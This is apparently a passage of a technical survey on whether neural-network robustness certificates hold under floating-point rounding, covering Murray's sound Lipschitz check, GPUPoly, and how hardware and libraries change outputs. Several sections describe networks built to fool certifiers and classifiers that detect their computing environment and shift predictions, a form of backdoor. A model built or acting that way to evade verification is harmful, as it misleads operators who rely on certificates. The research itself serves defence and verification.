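Many users of certificates would expect a conservative certifier to have enough slack to cover the rounding in the network. Whether it does depends on four quantities. Two of them, L and ε, appear in the certifier's check. Let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the real-number margin actually falls between x and any other point in the ball, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a margin anywhere in the ball. Suppose the certifier accepts x, so the computed margin at x is greater than L·ε. The true margin at x may be smaller than the computed one by ρ. Moving to another point in the ball lowers it by at most ℓ·ε, and the margin that the network computes there may be too small by another ρ. The computed margin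 at that point is therefore greater than

(L − ℓ)·ε − 2ρ,

and the certificate is true of the deployed network if (L − ℓ)·ε is at least 2ρ.

With L = 4, ℓ = 1 and ρ = 10^-6, the required slack is 2 × 10^-6. At ε = 0.3 the slack is 0.9, which is 450,000 times the requirement. At ε = 10^-7 it is 3 × 10^-7, which is too small. The slack shrinks in proportion to the radius but the rounding error does not, which explains why Murray could refute certificates for natural networks at tiny radii but not at standard ones.

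The slack is probably usually as large as in this example. A Lipschitz constant for a deep network is typically a product of worst cases, one per layer, and the margin can fall as fast as the constant allows only if an input triggers all of them at once. On CIFAR-10, Murray used attacks to show that at least 33.4% of the test images are not robust at the standard radius, while the real-arithmetic check certifies 46.12%. He takes the remaining 20.5%, which are in neither group, as a sign that the global bound is loose.

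The rounding errors are small. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* estimates the error in Lipschitz-based certification at around 10^-8 in single precision (float32), about the size of the last digits of the significand. Zombori and colleagues add that training normally produces weights that tolerate small disturbances, which is why networks work acceptably in low precision. On this view, rounding matters only for inputs that a conservative certifier would not certify anyway, as with CROWN and the borderline images.

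The opposing argument is that a real-arithmetic certificate contains neither ℓ nor ρ, so it does not show that the inequality holds for the network in question, even if it holds for typical networks. The estimate of 10^-8 is reasonable when the intermediate values are of ordinary size, but the certifier does not check their size. An adversary can therefore leave L and ℓ almost unchanged and raise ρ until the slack is gone, as in the manipulated networks. Such an adversary is realistic. Jia and Rinard describe an operator who uses a certifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source, and Zombori and colleagues expect that official approval procedures for AI systems might come to rely on certifiers. In both situations, the supplier of the weights has a motive to deceive the certifier.

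The slack can also disappear without an adversary. Researchers try to make certifiers less conservative so that they certify more inputs, and each improvement brings the bound closer to the true change in the margin. A complete certifier has no slack, so Jia and Rinard could refute its certificates at ordinary perturbation sizes on unaltered networks. Lower precision increases the slack a certificate needs. The unit roundoff of float16 is 8,192 times that of float32, so if ρ grows by the same factor, the slack in the example falls from 450,000 times the required amount to about 55 times.

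Jia and Rinard reject certifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as checking ε = 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, for complete certifiers that use floating point, because the gap between the claimed bound and the true one can be much larger than this allowance, and an attacker who designs the network can scale its scores at will. For a conservative certifier, the earlier objection still applies, since nobody can determine how large the allowance must be without a bound on ρ.

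Murray's null result supports the first argument only to the extent that his search could have found refutations. A refutation is conclusive because anyone can check the two images and the distance between them, but Murray states that failing to find one establishes nothing about the image in question. The search classified at most about a thousand candidates per certificate. On MNIST, leaving each of the 784 pixels alone or moving it by one intensity level already gives 2^784, or about 10^236, different images, all within 0.11 of the original and so well inside the radius of 0.3. The gradient also came from a float64 execution of the network, so it led the search to places where the margin was small without indicating where the float32 errors were large.

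The search found no refutations among roughly 9,570 certificates for the natural MNIST network, so the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate for similar images is about 0.03%. This doesn't bound the share of false certificates, which could be higher because the search might consistently miss the same kind of refuting image.

The same search refuted hundreds of certificates on the manipulated networks, so it can detect false certificates when rounding errors are large. Its failure to find any on the natural networks suggests that the errors there are not large. Rounding is therefore probably harmless for a float32 network that its operator trained in the ordinary way, at the standard radii of a conservative certifier. This conclusion rests on three fully connected networks, each of which Murray ran with one implementation of the arithmetic, and other environments could produce larger errors.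 For a network whose weights come from an untrusted supplier, the null result is not evidence that rounding is harmless. An operator who wants more than a probable answer needs an upper bound on the rounding error for the specific network. When Murray subtracted such a bound from the margin, the check rejected every false certificate that his searches had found.

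## Certificates that account for the network's rounding

The bound Murray subtracts from the margin must cover every input in the ball, and a certifier cannot run the network on all of them. He therefore derives the bound from the weights, the length of the input vector and the number format. He describes the resulting check as the first Lipschitz-based one that is both efficient and sound for floating-point execution.

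### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

The obvious repair to the real-arithmetic check, which compares the margin with L·ε, is a larger L that covers rounding as well, but rounding does not shrink as two inputs approach each other. Consider a float32 program that adds 1 to its input, which in exact arithmetic has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For the input 2^-24, the exact sum lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds to 1. The next larger float32 input is only 2^-47 away, but its sum rounds up to 1 + 2^-23. The output has changed 2^24 times as much as the input, or about 17 million times. (A format contains finitely many numbers, so strictly speaking some constant exists, but it would be far too large to certify anything.)

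Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network. He separately bounds the distance between the computed outputs and the exact ones.

### The error in one operation and in one layer

The derivation starts from the standard model of a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, written ∘. If the result does not overflow, the computed value is

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

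Here δ is the relative error, and η is the absolute error of a subnormal product or quotient. The constant a, half the smallest positive number in the format, is 2^-150 in float32 and 2^-25 in float16. For additions and subtractions η is zero, because the format can exactly represent any subnormal sum or difference of two of its numbers.

A layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function. Each entry of Wz is a sum of n products, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. One product goes through at most n roundings on its way into the sum, its own and those of up to n − 1 additions, so its relative error is at most

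γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1.

This is the factor that bounded the certifier's own sums, whatever the accumulation order. Applied to every row of the matrix, it gives

fl(Wz) = (W + ΔW)z + η, with |ΔW| ≤ γₙ|W|,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value and η is now a vector of tiny absolute errors. The computed product is thus almost exactly the true product of a slightly different matrix, in which no weight has changed by more than the fraction γₙ.

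| Inputs to the layer, n | n·u in float32 | γₙ in float32 | n·u in float16 | γₙ in float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (a typical hidden layer here) | 7.6 × 10^-6 | 7.6 × 10^-6 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 784 (MNIST image) | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 image) | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

When n·u is small, γₙ is almost equal to it. Above 1, γₙ grows much faster and soon becomes too large to be useful to the certifier. For example, a factor of 3.5 allows every weight to change by up to 350% of its value, which is enough to reverse its sign.

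### Ruling out overflow

The error model says nothing about a result that overflows, so the certifier must first show that none does, for any input in the ball. It keeps two numbers for each layer k. The first, rₖ, is an upper bound on the length of the vector that the layer would output in exact arithmetic. The second, Dₖ, is an upper bound on the distance between that vector and the computed one. For ReLU networks, the lengths follow from

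r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖·rₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖,

where ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm, which the certifier has already bounded by Gram iteration. The computed vector entering layer k is then no longer than rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁. The layer cannot overflow if two quantities stay below the largest finite number in the format:

- the largest absolute weight times (rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁), which bounds every single product;
- the length of the longest row of Wₖ times (rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁)(1 + γₙ), plus the largest absolute bias and a tiny allowance for subnormal products, which bounds every sum.

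The second bound must ignore the signs of the products because a partial sum can overflow even when positive and negative products cancel in the final sum.

Each layer's overflow check uses the previous layer's error bound, and a layer's error bound holds only if that layer has passed its overflow check. The certifier therefore works forwards, checking each layer for overflow and then computing its error bound. It starts from D₀ = 0 because the network receives its input exactly. All of Murray's models pass these checks comfortably in float32 and float64.

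### Following the error through the layers

Suppose the exact input to a layer is z and the computed input is z + d, where d is the error from earlier layers. Before adding the bias, the layer computes (W + ΔW)(z + d) instead of the exact Wz. Apart from the tiny absolute errors, the difference is Wd + ΔW(z + d). The first term is the earlier error after the layer multiplies it by W, which increases its norm by a factor of at most ‖W‖. The second term is new error, with norm at most γₙ·‖|W|‖·(r + D), where r bounds ‖z‖ and D bounds ‖d‖. Adding the bias rounds every entry once more. ReLU does no rounding and cannot increase the distance between two vectors.

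Sorting these terms by whether they multiply the old error gives the recursion

Dₖ = αₖ·Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ,

with

αₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ + κ·‖|Wₖ|‖,
βₖ = κ·‖|Wₖ|‖·rₖ₋₁ + u·‖bₖ‖ + a tiny absolute term,
κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ).

The factor κ combines the rounding in the matrix product with the rounding of that product when the layer adds the bias. In float32, αₖ is hardly larger than ‖Wₖ‖, so nearly all new error comes from the first term of βₖ, which is proportional to the size of the numbers the layer handles.

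The norm of |W| appears because rounding errors may add up even where terms with weights of opposite sign cancel. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) lengthens a vector by at most a factor of √2. Taking absolute values makes both rows (1, 1) and raises the maximum factor to 2. For the large matrices of a neural network, the difference can be much greater.

### The margin check

In the last layer, only the difference between two scores matters. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the rows of weights for the predicted class i and a competing class j. The error in the computed margin is at most

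E = (‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + κ·‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖)·D + κ·‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖·r + u(|bᵢ| + |bⱼ|) + a tiny absolute term,

where D and r come from the last hidden layer. Both scores inherit the same error from that layer, so part of it cancels in the subtraction, which is why the difference wᵢ − wⱼ appears. The machine rounds the two sums separately, however, and those errors can add up.

Write m for the exact margin, m̂ for the computed one, and x′ for any representable input in the ball. Three inequalities lead to the certificate:

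1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball, by the error bound at x′.
2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε, by the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre, by the error bound at x.

Together they show that m̂(x′) stays positive throughout the ball if

m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

for every competing class. The certifier pays for rounding twice because it can observe only a computed margin, while the Lipschitz step applies only to exact ones. It has to convert from computed to exact at x and back again at x′. E_ball is slightly larger than E_centre, since its recursion starts from the length ‖x‖ + ε instead of ‖x‖.

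This example uses invented numbers to show how the check works. A float32 network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no biases. The hidden layer has ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 8. For classes i and j, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ = 1.5 and ‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖ = 2. The input has length 10, ε is 0.3 and L is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

| Quantity | At x | Anywhere in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input, r₀ | 10 | 10.3 |
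| Error after the hidden layer, D₁ | 0.00374 | 0.00386 |
| Length after the hidden layer, r₁ | 20 | 20.6 |
| Error in the margin, E | 0.00592 | 0.00610 |

The two errors add up to about 0.012 and L·ε is 0.9, so the computed margin has to exceed 0.912. A margin of 0.95 passes. A margin of 0.91 falls short by 0.002, although it would pass the real-arithmetic check.

The same formulas explain why the check certifies no input at the standard radii on the manipulated networks that produced false certificates for ordinary test images. The large values in these networks leave L unchanged but increase r. In the MNIST version, they come from a bias of 10^6 on each of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer. The bias vector alone has a length of about 1.1 × 10^7. Multiplied by κ, this gives a rounding error of up to 87·‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖ in the margin, and the check deducts this error twice.

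### Why the check fails in float16

In float16, Murray's check is vacuous for every model he tried, meaning that it certifies nothing. The error bounds become too large, as the invented network shows. Its κ for the first layer rises from 0.00005 to 0.47 in float16, so the error bound after the hidden layer is about 37, although the exact vector there has length at most 20. E_centre and E_ball then add up to about 129. The exact margin cannot exceed 1.5 × 20 = 30, and even if every rounding error at x made the margin larger, the computed margin would stay below 94, so no input of this length could pass. The program also refuses any model with a layer in which n·u reaches 1, and for CIFAR-10 in float16, n·u is 1.5 in the first layer.

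The bound may overstate the error of real float16 networks, because it assumes that every rounding error has its largest size and the worst possible sign. That assumption is mild when γₙ is 0.00005 but very severe when it is 0.47. The bound also assumes that the machine adds in float16, but many accelerators multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. The theorem does not yet model this wider accumulation, which Murray names as future work. By a rough calculation, if the invented network added in float32 and rounded each finished sum once to float16, the two errors would come to about 0.17 instead of 129.

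### What the check costs

Every input that passes the new check also passes the real-arithmetic one, so accounting for rounding can only reduce the number of certificates. Murray measured the reduction on the full test sets of six dense ReLU classifiers running in float32. Three are the image models from the earlier searches. He trained two others to recognise handwritten characters from EMNIST, with 62 classes (ByClass) and 47 classes (Balanced). The sixth, HIGGS-1024, separates two kinds of simulated particle collision using 28 measurements. The table gives verified robust accuracy as a percentage.

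| Model | ε | Accuracy | Real arithmetic | Float32 check | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

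On MNIST, extending the guarantee to the deployed arithmetic reduces verified robust accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it removes more than half of the verified robust accuracy. The other models lose between 0.8 and 3.6 points.

Wider layers have longer sums and so larger rounding-error bounds. To measure the effect, Murray trained four HIGGS networks that differ only in width. Accounting for rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per hidden layer and by 5.93 points with 1,024. The share certified under real arithmetic stayed near 82.5% as width increased.

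An operator who can run the network in float64 avoids the loss. On every model Murray compared, the float64 check certified exactly the same inputs as the real-arithmetic check. The deduction is still necessary in float64, because his earlier search found float64 counterexamples with radii of around 10^-16 to 10^-15.

### Measuring a float64 run before deployment

The last column of the table uses measurements in place of some of the worst-case bounds. Before deployment, an operator can run the model in any format on any test input. Float64 represents every float32 weight exactly, so the same network can run unchanged in float64, where the worst-case bound on rounding error is hundreds of millions of times smaller than in float32.

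To tighten E_centre, the certifier runs x through the float32 and float64 versions of the network and measures the distance between their outputs at the last hidden layer. By the triangle inequality, this distance plus the float64 network's own small error bound gives a bound on the distance between the float32 output and the exact one. This bound replaces D at the centre, where the worst-case recursion may have overestimated the error many times over. On CIFAR-10, this change raises verified robust accuracy from 16.96% to 25.57%.

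The certifier can't measure the error at every other input in the ball, but it can reduce the lengths rₖ on which the bound depends. The worst-case rₖ assumes that every layer stretches its input as far as its spectral norm allows, which rarely happens with real inputs. The certifier can use the length of the layer's output in the float64 run, plus the furthest that a perturbation of size ε could move it, plus the float64 error bound. In the invented network, r₁ was 20.6 for the ball. If the float64 run gave a length of 6, the new value would be 6 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.6 before adding the float64 error bound. In a deep network, the smaller length also reduces the error bound for every later layer. With both measurements, CIFAR-10 reaches 27.52%, which recovers a little over half of the loss.

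These gains apply to inputs that the operator has run in float64. A system that certifies live inputs would have to run each one in both formats or accept the lower figure. The extra time is modest for networks of this size. On a laptop processor, the CIFAR-10 check takes about 6 milliseconds per input without measurements and about 14 with them.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses so much

Murray used the same hidden layers for EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10, but the share of certified inputs fell by only 1.16 percentage points on EMNIST-ByClass, against 27.2 on CIFAR-10. The size of the network therefore does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. The main difference is the length of the input relative to the radius. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the calculation, and so with r₀, whereas the allowance L·ε grows with ε. When r₀ is large and ε is small, rounding error makes up a larger share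 of what the margin has to cover.

| Model | r₀/ε | Mean rounding deduction ÷ mean L·ε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-ByClass | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS-512 | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

CIFAR-10 is at a disadvantage because its inputs have 3,072 values and a typical r₀ of 29.2, compared with 10.6 for EMNIST-ByClass, and its standard radius is less than half as large. The average margin therefore has to be more than twice L·ε, and relatively few inputs in this difficult task have a margin that large.

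The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network also sums about four times as many products as that of the EMNIST-ByClass network, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. For CIFAR-10, the ratio r₀/ε is about 6 times as large, and the rounding deduction relative to L·ε is about 14 times as large. If the weight matrices are otherwise similar, the formulas give a factor of about 23 for the error made in the first layer and about 6 for the error made in later layers, so the observed factor of 14 is plausible. An operator can estimate much of this before certification, since r₀/ε and the layer widths are already known.

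### Bound propagation with outward rounding

Several years earlier, researchers had claimed that certifiers based on bound propagation were sound for floating-point networks. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in 2018. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, they reported certifying 97% of the inputs they tested for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, in 133 seconds on average. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. The soundness claim does not extend to versions that call a solver, such as the one that Zombori and colleagues fooled.

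DeepPoly gives every neuron an interval of possible values, plus a lower and an upper bound that are linear formulas in the neurons of an earlier layer. To narrow the interval, it replaces the neurons in each formula with their own formulas, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. It then finds the formula's largest and smallest values in the permitted input region. A ReLU neuron needs approximation only if its interval contains both negative and positive values. In that case, DeepPoly bounds the ReLU function between two straight lines, which makes the method conservative.

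GPUPoly performs this calculation on graphics processors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes its two measures against rounding. The program stores the coefficients of the formulas as intervals and rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, which covers its own errors. To cover the network's errors, it also moves each term of a sum outwards to the next representable number. Müller and colleagues state that the resulting bounds contain every output the network could produce under any rounding mode and order of operations. These measures double the memory and more than double the number of operations.

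FMIPVerify, a certifier from 2024, uses mixed-integer linear programming over real intervals that account for the network's rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* instead translates the network into a C program and checks it with software verification tools.

| Method | Largest network in the reported tests | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 88,500 hidden units | 133 s on average |
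| DeepPoly, on ordinary processors | 230,000 neurons | 309 s (median) |
| GPUPoly | 967,000 neurons in 34 layers | about 0.03 s |
| FMIPVerify | networks for images of 7 × 7 pixels | not given |
| C translation | 170,000 parameters | not given |
| Murray's check | 5,120 hidden neurons | 0.004 s |

The FMIPVerify and C translation entries come from Murray's account of related work. He says that the FMIPVerify networks are about a tenth of the size of his own and that the software tools solve few of the problems in their benchmark. GPUPoly's largest network has almost 200 times as many neurons as Murray's. GPUPoly also handles convolutional networks and residual networks (which contain connections that skip layers), while his program handles neither.

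GPUPoly accounts for rounding and was still effective in tests by its developers, Müller and colleagues. On an MNIST network with 48,000 neurons, it certified 8,809 of 9,703 correctly classified images for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. CR-IBP, a faster certifier that ignores rounding, certified 5,312.

However, these results hold only for the number format GPUPoly computes in. The outward step is one unit in the last place of that format, so a float64 analysis certifies a float64 network. ERAN, the toolkit that includes GPUPoly, always passes it float64 weights and inputs. An operator who uses ERAN in the ordinary way and then deploys the network in float32 has a certificate for a different computation.

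### The comparison between Murray's check and GPUPoly

Murray ran GPUPoly on his five image models to find out how much its verified robust accuracy would fall if it had to be sound for a float32 network. The accuracies below are in per cent, and those for his own check use the float64 measurements.

| Model | Murray's check, real arithmetic | Murray's check, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly modified, float32 | GPUPoly unmodified, float32 |
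|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly does better than Murray's check on CIFAR-10 in real arithmetic, but it keeps only 3 of its 41 points once both methods account for float32 rounding. Murray attributes the losses to where each method adds its allowance for rounding. His check subtracts a single total allowance from the margin. GPUPoly widens every product in every substitution and carries the widened values into the next substitution, so the allowances compound with the network's depth and width.

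Several features of the test make GPUPoly's figures look better than they should. GPUPoly certifies a limit on the change to each pixel, whereas Murray's check limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. To convert the Euclidean limit ε into a per-pixel limit, he divided it by the square root of the number of inputs, so 0.3 on MNIST became 0.0107. Every change within this per-pixel limit is also within the Euclidean limit, which makes GPUPoly's task easier. The modified version of GPUPoly is also not a sound certifier for float32. Murray kept its float64 analysis and widened the products by the float32 rounding error, but still allowed only for float64 error in the additions. He chose this design because the unmodified float32 mode also does its own calculations in float32, and their errors ruin the analysis regardless of how the network behaves. When he set the modified version to float64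 as a check, it gave the same verdict as the original program on every image.

Murray tested his own method, and the choice of networks probably favours it. He trained them, or took them from his earlier work with Tobler and Syeda, using a procedure designed for Lipschitz-based certification. All are dense, and most are deep and narrow. On Fashion MNIST, GPUPoly was 30 points behind even before rounding was taken into account. The test does not include convolutional or residual networks, for which Müller and colleagues designed much of their program.

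The reported speeds also need careful interpretation. Murray's check took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on an Nvidia A10 graphics processor. Müller and colleagues had reported a median of 9 milliseconds for GPUPoly on an MNIST network with about three times as many neurons as Murray's. They used a V100, which is much faster than an A10 at float64 arithmetic, so the hardware probably explains part of the gap.

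The comparison is good evidence that GPUPoly's way of accounting for rounding performs poorly in float32 on deep dense networks. It does not show which method an operator should prefer for convolutional networks, because Murray's program cannot run on them.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem covers networks that alternate matrix products with activation functions the machine computes without rounding. ReLU, absolute value and hard tanh (which cuts values off at −1 and 1) qualify, but sigmoid and ordinary tanh do not. Murray thinks the theorem probably already covers convolutions with zero padding, which are matrix products in another form, if the certifier has a sound bound on their spectral norm. Residual connections and separate batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) add rounding that the theorem does not account for, and he expects each to need one more term in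 the bound.

The arithmetic has to follow IEEE 754, with rounding to nearest and full support for subnormal numbers. Some software silently departs from this. When Murray tested TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, he found that it replaces subnormal numbers with zero in both float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn this off. He therefore ran his experiments in a different library.

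Replacing subnormals with zero changes only the small absolute terms in the derivation. In float32, the error η of a single operation can then reach 2^-126 instead of 2^-150, and additions can also have this error. Input values may become zero too, so D₀ is no longer exactly zero. An appendix derives the enlarged constants, and a certificate that uses them holds whether or not the machine keeps subnormals. The extra deduction is negligible in float32, but without it the proof does not apply to a TensorFlow deployment.

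## How the same network differs between computing environments

The handling of subnormal numbers is one of many details that can change a network's output while its weights stay the same. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran fixed image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms and obtained up to 26 different outputs for the same input. In an example from their slides, two Intel processors labelled an input "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labelled it "coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996.

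Such label changes are rare. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that in medical image models a numerical difference is harmless as long as the margin is large. But a certificate covers every input in a ball, including those with the smallest margins. An operator may also certify a network on one machine and run it on another.

### What changes while the weights stay fixed

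Many of the differences come from the accumulation order. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, took a matrix with 10,000 entries of 0.01 and computed the sum of their squares on two Nvidia GPUs. The exact answer is 1. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905, because the software groups the terms differently for the two chips. (The A100's answer is the best possible in float32, since the stored value of 0.01 is slightly too small. The H100's answer is 15 float32 steps lower.)

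On ordinary processors, the order of additions depends on the width of the vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A processor with 256-bit instructions can keep eight float32 partial sums and combine them at the end, and one with 512-bit instructions can keep sixteen. Schlögl and colleagues found that the outputs of two-core machines fell into groups that largely matched this width. The number of cores also matters. Intel's Ice Lake and Skylake processors gave different outputs with two cores but the same outputs with four, because each core's share of the work was then too small for the additional 512-bit instructions that only Ice Lake has.

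The batch size, the number of inputs that the network processes together, can also change the order of the arithmetic. A larger batch means larger matrices, and the library may pick a different routine for them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested language models on Nvidia GPUs and found that adding other inputs to a batch generally changed the results for the first input, though the content of the added inputs made no difference.

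Some GPU routines use atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the program add their partial results to one memory location as soon as they finish, so the order of the additions varies from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for models with integer weights. According to Szász and colleagues, Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed in 2025 that reordering additions and similar operations is enough to create adversarial inputs.

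Libraries may also switch algorithms. In the 2023 tests, TensorFlow timed the available convolution algorithms on the GPU just before the first run and used the fastest. It timed each one only once, so other activity on the machine could change which one it chose. Schlögl and colleagues ran one network 33 times on the same input and the same P100 GPU. The runs used six combinations of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

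Fused operations combine several steps and round less often. A fused multiply-add, for example, computes a·b + c with a single rounding. Take a = b = 1 + 2^-12 and c = −(1 + 2^-11) in float32. The exact product is 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24, which rounds to 1 + 2^-11, so multiplying and then adding gives 0. The fused operation gives the correct answer, 2^-24.

The matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs do not follow IEEE 754's rounding rules. Cankaya describes how the A100 multiplies numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. The unit adds eight products and a running total in one step. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window, adds the numbers as integers, and cuts the result down to float32. Other generations of GPU use different windows and group the products differently. The standard also does not fix the results of functions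 such as the exponential, and Nvidia's hardware versions of some functions differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place.

Different libraries perform the same operations in different ways. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can selectively amplify the small differences between libraries such as Intel MKL, Nvidia CUDA and Apple Accelerate. Updates to a single library can also change a model's internal values. Cankaya measured changes of 1–5% after major updates, but none on an A100 between CUDA 12.8 and 12.9.

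Flushing subnormal numbers to zero usually has a negligible effect, but later operations can magnify it. In float32, 2^-100 × 2^-30 is the subnormal number 2^-130. If the program then multiplies by 2^120, the answer is 2^-10 on a machine that keeps subnormals and 0 on one that flushes them.

In Cankaya's rough ranking, the number format has the largest effect, followed by the software that computes attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another), then the GPU model, and then the batch size and other settings. The ranking is for language models at low precision and may not hold for a float32 image classifier. The differences are regular enough that *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to identify the system a model runs on.

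### The certification problem for a deployed network

Szász and colleagues define what a certificate has to prove once the environment matters. Let E be the computing environment and X the set of inputs that its number format can represent. For an input x′, let r(x′, E) be the set of all margin vectors that the network might compute in that environment. The certificate for x is true in E if

z ≥ 0 for every x′ in X with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every z in r(x′, E),

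where z ≥ 0 means that no margin is negative. The set r(x′, E) contains every result with a probability above zero, so an accumulation order that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as the usual one. The definition also accepts a margin of exactly zero, and rounding can turn a slightly negative margin into zero, so the classifier's rule for ties matters here too.

### Why interval bounds can miss a result

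Rounded interval arithmetic protects the certifier's own calculation, but it does not account for a deployed network that adds the same numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues prove this with the sum of 1, 1 and 2^24 (16,777,216). A float32 certifier that adds the two ones first gets 2 and then 16,777,218, both without rounding, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. If the deployed network starts with 2^24 and adds the ones separately, each addition rounds back to 16,777,216, which is outside the certifier's interval.

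The interval would have been wide enough if the certifier had used the network's order. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218], and adding the second 1 gives [16,777,216, 16,777,220]. An interval computed in one order always contains the rounded result for that order. To cover all orders, a certifier could look for the ones that give the smallest and largest results, but sorting the terms by size does not find them. For 2^24, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2^24 + 6, while smallest to largest gives 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general.

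Certifiers such as DeepZ widen their intervals further to allow for the network's rounding, but this is not always enough. A network that starts with 2^24 and adds nine ones, one at a time, loses each of them to rounding and returns 2^24. If DeepZ adds the ones first, its lower bound is still about 2^24 + 4 after the widening, which is above the network's output. Szász and colleagues conclude that no method they know of is sound when the order of operations can vary, despite explicit claims to the contrary in the manual for ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepZ. Their example probably also counts against the claim by Müller and colleagues that GPUPoly's bounds hold for any order, though Szász and colleagues did not test it.

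### Networks that change their behaviour with the environment

To test certifiers in practice, Szász and colleagues built MNIST classifiers that detect their computing environment. Each contains a sum of constants whose computed value depends on the floating-point format or the order of addition. For some values of the sum, the network classifies normally, and for others it shifts every prediction to the next class. In the table, W is the number above which the format cannot represent odd integers (2^24 in float32 and 2^53 in float64).

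| Network | Sum | Result from left to right | Exact value | Predictions shift if the result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 in float32, 1 in float64 | 1 | 0 |
| Order1 | W/4 four times, 1, −W/4 four times; all repeated 15 times | 0 | 15 | not 0 |
| Order2 | 2/512 added 512 times, then W − W | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 1 added 512 times, then W − W | 512 | 512 | 0 |

In Order3, the small terms add up to 512 before W is added, and W + 512 is exactly representable. But if W is added first or second, every remaining 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which happens in few of the possible orders. In Order2, the small terms are lost if W is added anywhere in roughly the first half of the sum, so many more orders give 0.

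The Precision network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in float64 and 0.11% in float32. A second version was accurate in float32 but not in float64. Szász and colleagues tested the other three networks with two libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on a CPU and a GPU.

| Environment | Batch size | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
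| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

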